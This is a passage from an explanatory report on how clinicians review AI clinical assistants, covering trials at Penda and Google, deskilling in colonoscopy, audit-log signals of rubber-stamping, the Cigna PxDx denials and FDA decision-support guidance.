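From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for a year. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool, read the records of 5,666 visits and rated each part of the visit. The error rates below are for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. They are calculated from the relative reductions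 and the numbers of errors averted that Korom and colleagues report.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The high treatment error rates cover a broad category, which includes a missing follow-up plan as well as a wrong drug. The physicians also agreed only a little more often than chance about which visits contained a treatment error (kappa = 0.22), so the absolute rates are doubtful. Poor agreement doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool.

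A more serious concern is that the physicians judged the care from the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care. Clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medication less often. That is harder to attribute to longer notes, although a fuller note can make a prescription look better justified.

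Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. The extra time was concentrated in visits where they repeatedly revised the record.

### Unresolved red warnings

Penda tracked the share of visits that were "left in red", meaning the model's last response about at least one part of the visit was still red. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could count the warnings they would have seen.

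At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference. Heavy simultaneous use had slowed the system, and some clinicians may not have seen the warnings in time as a result. Penda sped up the software, began coaching clinicians individually, and appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool. It also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

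Treatment errors followed the same pattern. They were only 4% lower with the assistant in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower afterwards. Evaluators who stopped after a month could have concluded that the assistant didn't work, when much of the problem was how Penda had introduced it.

A falling left-in-red rate does not prove that care improved, since a clinician can sometimes clear a warning by adding a sentence to the notes. The colours were somewhat related to quality. The physician panel found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. Green meant that the AI had approved the treatment, so a clinician who assumed that a green tick ruled out treatment errors would have been wrong in about a third of those visits.

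### The randomized trial of patients' recovery

Korom and colleagues found no clear effect on patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician didn't. Most patients didn't answer. A later trial at Penda was designed to measure recovery. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) announced the trial's publication on June 26.

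Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They followed 9,347 patients for 14 days, and experts judged whether the treatment had failed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

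After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. Failures were too rare for the trial to distinguish no benefit from a modest one.

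The clinicians' decisions did look better on paper. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to consider the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the AI, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But narrower checks of prescribing showed no improvement. Among patients with a fever, 46% received correct antibiotic treatment without the AI and 42% with it, a difference well within chance. (Correct treatment included withholding antibiotics from patients who didn't need them.)

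Agweyu and colleagues also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red warnings. The experts rated 92% of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases.

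Clinicians in the trial left part of the assistant's advice unused even though it was usually sound, whereas doctors are right to override most ordinary drug-safety alerts. Following more of the advice might have had a larger effect on patients, but the trial had no arm in which clinicians did so. Neither Penda study measured how the AI would have managed the patients alone, so both can show only whether the assistant helps, not what the clinician's judgment adds to it.

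### GPT-4 with and without a physician

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports the best-known early trial with an AI-alone arm. The trial ran from November 2023 to April 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4. Goh and colleagues gave 92 American physicians up to five written cases, based on real patients, and asked them what to do next. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources.

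Using GPT-4 improved the physicians' scores, which averaged 43.0 out of 100 with it and 35.7 without it. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7, so physicians using the model did not do measurably better than the model alone.

The second finding is much weaker than the first. The AI-alone arm had only 25 answers, five for each case, and the confidence interval runs from a 9-point advantage for GPT-4 alone to a 7-point advantage for the physicians who used it. The researchers wrote the instructions for GPT-4 in that arm, whereas the physicians, many of whom rarely used such tools, had to write their own. The physicians also used the chatbot as they pleased rather than checking a finished plan.

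The scores aren't error rates either, because the marking scheme gave credit for good answers and took nothing off for wrong ones. A physician who removed a dangerous suggestion from the model's answer would have gained no points. A separate analysis of harm found little difference between physicians with and without GPT-4. Reviewers rated 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 as potentially causing severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those without.

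Physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. Goh and colleagues suggest that the extra time may have helped by letting physicians pause and think. The GPT-4 group's advantage shrank only slightly, to 5.4 points, when adjusted for time spent.

### Physicians editing plans from g-AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested review more directly. In this Google study, an AI system called g-AMIE interviewed patients by text without giving them medical advice. It then drafted a note with a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient, for a physician to approve. The plan could include tests, drugs and referrals, so it resembles a set of drafted orders, though written as text.

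Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario was run three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to take a history, give no advice and write up a plan.

Twenty more experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the plans without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They could edit anything, then either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. Other physicians rated both the original and edited plans. The study therefore measures AI plans with and without physician review on the same cases, which few other studies do.

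The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. The rate was the same for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% for the early-career physicians.

The edits to g-AMIE's work improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20, so the evidence that the edits did harm is suggestive but not strong. The same reviewers improved the diagnoses more often when a person wrote the draft, in 12 scenarios for the early-career physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

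Reviewers' edits had a more mixed effect on g-AMIE's plans. They tended to worsen the choice of tests, where the system was already strong, and to improve the arrangements for follow-up. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected made-up details. Such details appeared in roughly one in eight of g-AMIE's notes and at least as often in the human clinicians' notes.

Several factors could explain why physicians with a median of 12 years' experience did not improve the AI's diagnoses overall. A draft that starts near the top of the scale has more room to get worse than to improve. Many edits shortened the notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the raters may have preferred the longer version. The reviewers had no special training for the task and couldn't ask the patient questions. The raters considered the message to the patient inappropriately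 edited in 43% of g-AMIE's scenarios, but physicians can reasonably disagree about how to word a message or how soon to see someone.

Even so, the result is consistent with the comparison at Cedars-Sinai Connect, which also gave reason to doubt that physicians are correcting the AI when they depart from it.

Both comparisons mostly measure typical quality, while the main purpose of a signature is to stop the occasional dangerous order, so neither shows that review is useless. A reviewer could prevent one death and still lower the average rating by making ten plans slightly worse. Sixty scenarios are also too few to contain many rare errors. A trial of review as a safeguard would have to count the severe errors that reviewers remove separately from those they introduce.

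Review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation, although that figure comes from comparison with an earlier study. Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' work, probably because its notes were longer. If the edits don't improve the plan, review should be compared with no review at all, and physicians are then spending about 60% of the time of a consultation for little measured benefit.

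### After the assistant is switched off

The main evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval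 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

The study is observational, so something other than the AI may have changed between the two periods. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI was introduced. The researchers could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the records gave no reason for 37% of them. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a drop across several centres and most of the doctors points to a real change in behaviour. That pattern makes a fault at one centre unlikely, but it does not rule out some other change that affected all four.

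The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports an adenoma detection rate of 25.3% for examinations with AI, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. In 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If the software worked as well in Poland, the 25.3% suggests either that the doctors had become considerably worse or that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. With samples of this size, the 25.3% could also differ from both rates without AI by chance.

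Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested to The ASCO Post that the earlier randomized trials may also have been affected. If the doctors in those trials had already used AI regularly, their unaided performance may have been worse than normal, which would make the AI look more helpful than it was. This is the same distortion as in Clinic A, and trials can avoid it by measuring doctors' performance before they first use the software.

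It is also unclear how much the missed adenomas mattered. Detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, barely changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). The doctors found cancer in 6 patients before and 8 after. The drop seems to have been mainly in smaller growths, but the study was too small to rule out an effect on the dangerous ones.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no sign that doctors lost skill. According to the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection of high* (2026), detection rates kept improving even when the doctors worked without the software, particularly among those who were already good. Three years is a much better test than three months, since doctors might rely on a new tool at first and adjust later.

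The letter draws a different warning from the same data. Doctors found more large adenomas without the AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones, so a doctor's detection rate can rise while the examination gets worse. The statistics make chance an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out a difference between the patients. If the letter is right, the adenoma detection rate is a poor measure of skill, which weakens both the Polish evidence that doctors lost skill and the Japanese evidence that they didn't.

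Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from their assistant. The share of visits in which the AI's first response to at least one part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. For treatments, the first response came before the clinician had seen any advice about the treatment, so clinicians with the tool were apparently making fewer mistakes. They may also have learned how to write notes that avoid red responses. Penda didn't take the tool away, so it isn't known whether the improvement would have lasted without it.

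AI Consult flags possible errors after clinicians have made a decision, which is how people are often taught. The colonoscopy software points out polyps while the doctor is still looking. An assistant that drafts orders is closer to the colonoscopy software, because the doctor sees an answer before having to produce one. That is a reason to expect some loss of skill with drafted orders, although spotting a polyp is a visual task, and choosing a dose depends more on knowledge and remembering to check.

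Loss of skill would matter for drafted orders even if the software never went down, because a doctor uses much the same knowledge to check a dose as to choose one. A doctor who has signed drafted Bactrim prescriptions for two years may no longer think of kidney function when writing or reviewing one. Both the error rate after withdrawal and the catch rate would then get worse. A hospital could test for this by switching the assistant off for randomly chosen clinicians for a few weeks. It would have to compare their orders with the ones they wrote before they had the assistant, and with those of colleagues who had never used it.

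## Time, clicks and other traces of review

Seeding errors or switching the assistant off takes planning, but any hospital with an electronic health record already logs what clinicians do on screen. These logs can sometimes show that a doctor did not read a draft, but they are much weaker evidence that a doctor checked it.

### What an audit log records

US privacy law requires health record systems to keep an audit log, mainly so hospitals can see who has looked at a patient's chart. *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation* explains that each click that displays or changes patient data adds a row with the action, time, patient and user. The row may also include the user's role, the item opened and the workstation, according to *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026). That paper gives the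 example of an emergency physician who opens a brain scan result at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. That row alone doesn't show whether the click was routine or a sign of poor coordination, so an analyst has to read the rows around it.

For the Bactrim order in the invented example, a careful doctor might leave these rows:

| Time | Action | Item |
|---|---|---|
| 11:52:04 | Open | Drafted Bactrim order |
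| 11:52:09 | Open | Kidney function results |
| 11:52:17 | Open | Medication list |
| 11:52:25 | Open | Drafted Bactrim order |
| 11:52:34 | Discard | Drafted Bactrim order |

A doctor who approved the order at once would leave only two rows, one for opening it and one for signing it. The longer log is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the doctor noticed the creatinine clearance among the other results. Scrolling may be missing as well, because moving down a page that has already loaded need not display any new data. Nor does the log include a question to the patient or a phone call to the pharmacist. (Eye tracking, as in the intensive care simulation, records where a doctor looks, but not what the doctor takes in.)

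Researchers can test a log against direct observation, which *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* describes as the gold standard. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* did this for 101 clinic visits and found small average differences between logged and observed times. But it compared steps such as logging in and out, which are much easier to observe than reading.

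Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that ordinary audit logs also don't record the use of AI models. A hospital may know when a doctor signed an order but not what the draft contained before the doctor changed it, or which version of the software wrote it. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard for recording each use of a model. Its nine fields include the model's version, input and output, the user and, where possible, what happened to the patient. They have tried it in four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam, none of which involved drafted orders.

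### Dwell time for alerts

Dwell time is the time a draft or alert is on screen before the clinician responds. For an alert, an analyst subtracts the time it appeared from the time the clinician closed it. Dwell time is harder to measure for a draft, because the clinician may leave it and come back. In the log above, 30 seconds passed between opening the draft and discarding it, but the draft was on screen for only 14 seconds if the other pages covered it.

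*Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced dwell time as a measure for drug-interaction alerts. The median for 25,965 alerts was 8 seconds, but times ranged from 1 to 4,913 seconds (about 82 minutes). In the longest cases, the prescriber had presumably gone to do something else. Dwell time is therefore an upper limit on how long someone read the alert. A very short time is better evidence that the prescriber didn't read it carefully than a long time is that they did.

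*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University Health System, excluding any that stayed open for more than ten minutes. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. Patient safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the rest. This may mean clinicians took them more seriously, but safety alerts were also less familiar and more likely to require a typed answer or a changed order.

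Dwell times tend to fall as clinicians get used to an alert. After Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, the median dwell time was 10 seconds for the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, found a steeper fall at a hospital in Singapore, where an alert reminded doctors to consider removing a patient's urinary catheter. Doctors took an average of 5.90 seconds the first time they saw it and 2.43 seconds the 60th time. They dismissed 91% of the 66,049 alerts, most of them in under 3 seconds.

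Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the dismissals partly to habit, but doctors could also have recognized the alert at a glance. It came back every time a doctor opened the chart until someone ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason to keep it, and a doctor saw it about eight times per patient on average. Elias and colleagues similarly acknowledge that clinicians may have understood the alerts they closed quickly.

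### Time spent on AI drafts

No one appears to have published data on how long clinicians spend on AI-drafted orders before signing them. The closest studies cover AI-drafted notes and messages, and they measure time in incompatible ways.

The largest study, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, 2026), covers 1,295 clinicians at a Swedish healthcare provider. The median editing time was 93 seconds per note and didn't fall with experience. Editing time ran from the first change to the last, so it left out any reading before the first change and included interruptions between changes.

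The analysis also excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, or 37% of the original total. Clinicians may have accepted these notes as written, edited them later in the health record or thrown them away, and there was no data to distinguish these cases. Rubber-stamped notes would have no edits and so would be in this excluded group. The 93-second figure therefore provides little evidence about rubber-stamping.

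*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports a median active editing time in emergency departments of 19.2 minutes for AI-assisted notes and 18.4 minutes for the same clinicians' ordinary notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-assisted figure is about 12 times the Swedish one, but the two studies timed different activities, so the comparison doesn't show that emergency doctors review drafts 12 times as thoroughly.

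Many studies don't explain what they timed. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review, found 58 articles that measured active use of the record, but only 34 described or cited a definition of it. Epic's measure uses a five-second threshold for inactivity, so a doctor who reads a draft for 30 seconds without touching the mouse could appear idle for most of that time.

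Logs provide especially little information about drafts that clinicians don't use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), the NYU Langone study, found that the system drafted replies to all messages, including the 80% that received no response. In a passage quoted by TechTarget, the researchers acknowledged that it was "difficult to determine with certainty" whether clinicians had read the drafts they didn't use.

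### A floor for reading time

Suppose a draft contains 120 words and the doctor reads 240 words a minute, about the speed implied by the estimates in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. Reading the draft would take 30 seconds. A doctor who signs after 3 seconds has had time to read about 12 words. Even someone who reads twice as fast would need 15 seconds, so the doctor did not read the draft in full.

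This conclusion holds only if the log counts every time the draft was on screen. A doctor may have read the draft between patients, closed it and returned to sign it an hour later.

If a doctor signs a drafted order after 40 seconds, the log shows only that there was enough time to read the draft. The doctor may have spent 35 of those seconds talking to a nurse, or may have read every word without checking any of it against the chart.

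A reading floor is less useful for orders because they are short. The Bactrim prescription might contain 15 words, which take about 4 seconds to read. A doctor who signed it after 5 seconds would meet the floor but would not have had time to look up the patient's kidney function on another screen. A hospital could set a higher floor for drugs that require a laboratory result, but would have to lower it if the software displayed that result beside the dose.

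### Signals of rubber-stamping

A hospital could use reading time and other signals from its logs to identify doctors who don't review drafts properly. Any of these signals can wrongly flag a doctor who has reviewed the drafts properly or miss one who hasn't.

| Signal | How it can arise despite proper review | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time below the reading floor | The doctor read the draft earlier | A draft left open while the doctor does something else |
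| Time that does not rise with complexity | The doctor did the difficult checking before opening the draft | A doctor who skims long drafts for longer but checks none of them |
| Source data never opened | The result appears beside the draft, or the doctor remembers it | A doctor who opens the results without reading them |
| Batch signing | The doctor checked each draft and signed them all at the end | A doctor who approves unread drafts one at a time |
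| Acceptance that does not fall when draft quality falls | The new errors are impossible to spot from the chart | Rubber-stamping while draft quality stays the same |
| Faster approval or fewer changes late in a shift | Later cases are simpler | A doctor who rubber-stamps from the start of the day |

The Groningen study of drafted messages shows how easy it is to misread the second signal. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues took the replies that kept at least 10% of the draft and split them into short and long. Clinicians spent a median of 56 seconds before starting a short reply and 55 seconds before starting a long one, although the short drafts typically had 34 words and the long ones about 100. At 240 words a minute, the long drafts should have taken about 16 seconds more to read. But the clinicians then spent 145 seconds writing the long replies, compared with 43 for the short ones, so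 they may have read the drafts as they edited. The same pattern would be more worrying when a doctor signs an order with one click, because there is no editing stage in which to read the draft.

*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* shows one way to check whether clinicians consult the source data. Primary care providers opened the patient's record immediately after 34% of 616 alerts, and after 55% of those that recommended a medication. For drafted orders, a hospital could list the results each drug requires and check whether the doctor displayed them before signing. It would have to choose how far back to look, because counting only the seconds before the signature would miss a result the doctor saw during the visit, while counting the whole week would include results the doctor may have forgotten.

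Batch signing makes times hard to interpret. If a doctor opens a list of eight orders and signs them all after 40 seconds, the average is 5 seconds per order, but the doctor might have spent 33 seconds on one difficult order and 1 second on each of the others.

The most direct sign of rubber-stamping is an acceptance rate that doesn't fall when the drafts get worse. Suppose a faulty update raises the draft error rate from 2% to 10%. If Reviewer A's catch rate stays at 80% and needless-change rate at 3.2%, A's acceptance rate will fall from 95.3% to 89.1%. Reviewer B, who changes 7% of drafts at random, will still accept 93%.

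The hospital needs separate evidence that the drafts have got worse to use this signal. MedLog might help, since it showed that a model for predicting missed appointments performed worse in severe weather. Smaller changes are difficult to detect. If the error rate rose from 2% to 4%, A's acceptance rate would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, and the hospital would need roughly 3,400 drafts from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

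Some evidence suggests that review gets faster during the day. In an orthopaedic clinic described in *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, editing an AI-drafted note took an average of 66 seconds in the morning and 45 seconds in the afternoon. The study covered only 68 visits, but the published averages and spread suggest that chance would rarely produce such a gap. Afternoon visits may have been simpler, since writing notes without AI was also faster then. But writing time fell by only 9%, compared with 32% for editing, so simpler visits probably don't explain the whole difference. The times don't show whether the afternoon notes contained more errors.

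### Combining the signals

Two weak signals together can be considerably more informative than either alone. Suppose a doctor leaves 10% of drafts unchecked, and signs 60% of the unchecked drafts and 10% of the checked ones in less time than the reading floor. Of the drafts signed that fast, 40% will be unchecked. Suppose the doctor also fails to open the relevant results for 80% of unchecked drafts and 30% of checked ones, regardless of how fast they are signed. Among drafts that show both signals, 64% will be unchecked.

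This calculation assumes that the two signals are independent among checked drafts and also among unchecked ones. They often won't be, because a doctor who knows the patient well may sign quickly and have no need to open the results. The second signal then adds less evidence than the calculation suggests.

A hospital would learn more by combining signals that have different innocent explanations. A doctor who knows the patients well could sign quickly and leave results unopened, but that knowledge wouldn't explain why the doctor accepts as many drafts as before when the drafts get worse.

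### Cigna and the 1.2-second average

The best-known use of review times as evidence concerns insurance payments, not clinical orders. The US insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to decide whether to pay for certain tests and procedures that patients have already had. The software checks whether the diagnosis on each claim is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that procedure. If it isn't, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the denial.

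ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees, who said the doctors didn't see patients' records and signed denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

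With an average of about 1.2 seconds per case, the doctors could have reviewed only a few cases carefully. They could have spent 30 seconds each on at most 4% of the cases, even if they spent no time on the others. At that average, all 300,000 cases would have taken about 100 hours.

The times don't show how many denials were wrong, because a fixed rule can give the right answer without anyone reading the file. In at least one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test and upheld the denial on appeal, but an outside reviewer later found that the test had been medically necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so a low number of appeals would not be good evidence that the denials were correct.

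Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It added that the reviews happen after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal law on employee benefits. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna argued that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

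The California lawsuit is still under way. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) reports that a federal judge allowed part of it to proceed on March 31, 2025. According to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), three plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members by not having a physician assess each case individually, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law.

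On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). In the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the two sides had proposed deadlines of January 11, 2027 for Cigna's response and March 15 for the plaintiffs' reply. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

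### Fast experts and interrupted doctors

Review times for drafted orders will rarely be as easy to interpret as Cigna's, partly because experts can review familiar orders quickly. The Mayo Clinic pharmacists took a median of 10 seconds per order, and no one has shown that they were careless.

The evidence on seniority is mixed. In Singapore, doctors of all ranks, from interns to attending physicians, dismissed the catheter alert at similar speeds. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which senior doctors read only 17% of their alerts, while junior doctors read 78%. A doctor can be fast because of skill or because of not reading. An experienced doctor may recognize a standard dose at once, but can't know a patient's creatinine result without looking at it. Comparing doctors' times with their own usual times for similar orders would be fairer than applying one threshold to everyone,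 although it would miss a doctor who has always rushed.

Interruptions make hasty review look slow. If a doctor glances at a draft for 3 seconds, takes a two-minute phone call and then signs, the log shows 123 seconds. Researchers usually discard extreme times and report medians. In Sanmark's study, shortening the cut-off from three hours to 30 minutes changed the median only from 93 to 87 seconds. The median is stable for a large group of notes, but it doesn't correct the time for any one signature. An analyst can subtract time that the log shows the doctor spent in another patient's chart, but can't subtract a phone call the log doesn't record.

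### Targets and surveillance

Review times and clicks become less informative once doctors know the hospital judges them by these measures. A doctor who has to spend 30 seconds on each draft can leave it open while answering messages, and a doctor who has to open the laboratory results can click on them without reading them. The Swedish scribe enforces a review period before clinicians can transfer a note to the record, and site managers can monitor how often clinicians edit. Neither measure guarantees that anyone reads the draft, because a clinician can wait out the delay and changing one word counts as an edit. Minimum times and required clicks also slow down doctors who review quickly and well.

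Clinicians also have good reasons to object to this kind of monitoring. Hospitals originally kept audit logs for security and compliance, and the logs leave out much of a doctor's work. A doctor who settles a doubtful dose by phoning the pharmacist may look less careful in the logs than one who clicks through five screens without reading them. Doctors also risk public exposure. ProPublica named individual Cigna doctors and published how many claims each had denied.

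Eberhard and colleagues distinguish using logs to study workflows and teams from using them to assess, discipline or score individuals. They argue that hospitals should treat individual evaluation as high-risk and require separate justification and oversight. Under that approach, a hospital could examine whether its doctors as a group approve renewals faster when the queue is long, without identifying anyone. But a group average could conceal one doctor who signs every renewal within 2 seconds, and whose patients would have a strong interest in the hospital finding out.

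## What regulators require of human review

The law requires few hospitals to collect any of this evidence. A rule on human review can require that a person makes or approves the decision, that the person is able to review the AI's output, or that someone shows the review catches errors. As of December 2026, the main American and European rules require a person's involvement, the ability to review, or both, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

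### The FDA's test for decision support software

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps to determine whether software is a medical device. Makers of devices typically need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria for the exclusion:

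1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and laboratory results.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

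The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and showing the professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. For the Bactrim draft in the invented example, that could mean telling the doctor that the software had no creatinine result. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its users have the time and training to review the suggestions, but it is still a device because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it used or which variables mattered most.

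The criterion depends on whether the software is intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. A developer can meet it without measuring how often clinicians do so or catch a wrong recommendation. The FDA comes closest to asking for such evidence when it remarks that some developers may need to do usability testing. Software can therefore avoid device regulation under this criterion even if clinicians rarely review its advice.

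The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also warns that urgency increases automation bias. But its examples involve urgent medical problems such as stroke and sepsis. Renewing a blood pressure drug isn't urgent in that sense, even if a full inbox leaves the doctor only a minute for it.

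### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. Critics of the 2022 version had argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The most important change for drafted orders is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements for software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA still considers a specific treatment output to fall outside the exclusion.

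That is close to a drafted Bactrim prescription. But doctors can often choose among several antibiotics for a urinary infection, and the guidance doesn't explain who decides that only one is appropriate. None of its examples covers an order drafted from a recorded visit. Software that only writes down what the doctor said may not be making a recommendation, but software that fills in the dose arguably is.

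The revision also moved time pressure and automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. The FDA now treats them as reasons a professional may be unable to review a recommendation, not as signs that the software is directing the decision. Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first.

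In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that proposes tests more directly relevant to human review. The paper ranks software by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting under a clinician's supervision to acting alone, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Prescribing a drug and starting a set of orders both count as acting. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the tests, which cover dosing for patients with poor kidney function, automation bias, and whether the software stops for human approval before an irreversible step. After launch, independent clinicians might also check samples of the software's real output. These checks would estimate the draft error rate, but not the catch rate unless the clinicians also examined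 what the reviewer had signed.

These ideas are a long way from becoming rules. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft guidance nor a proposed change of policy. The paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices in the first place, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. By the time comments closed in October, the agency had received hundreds of them, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

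### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

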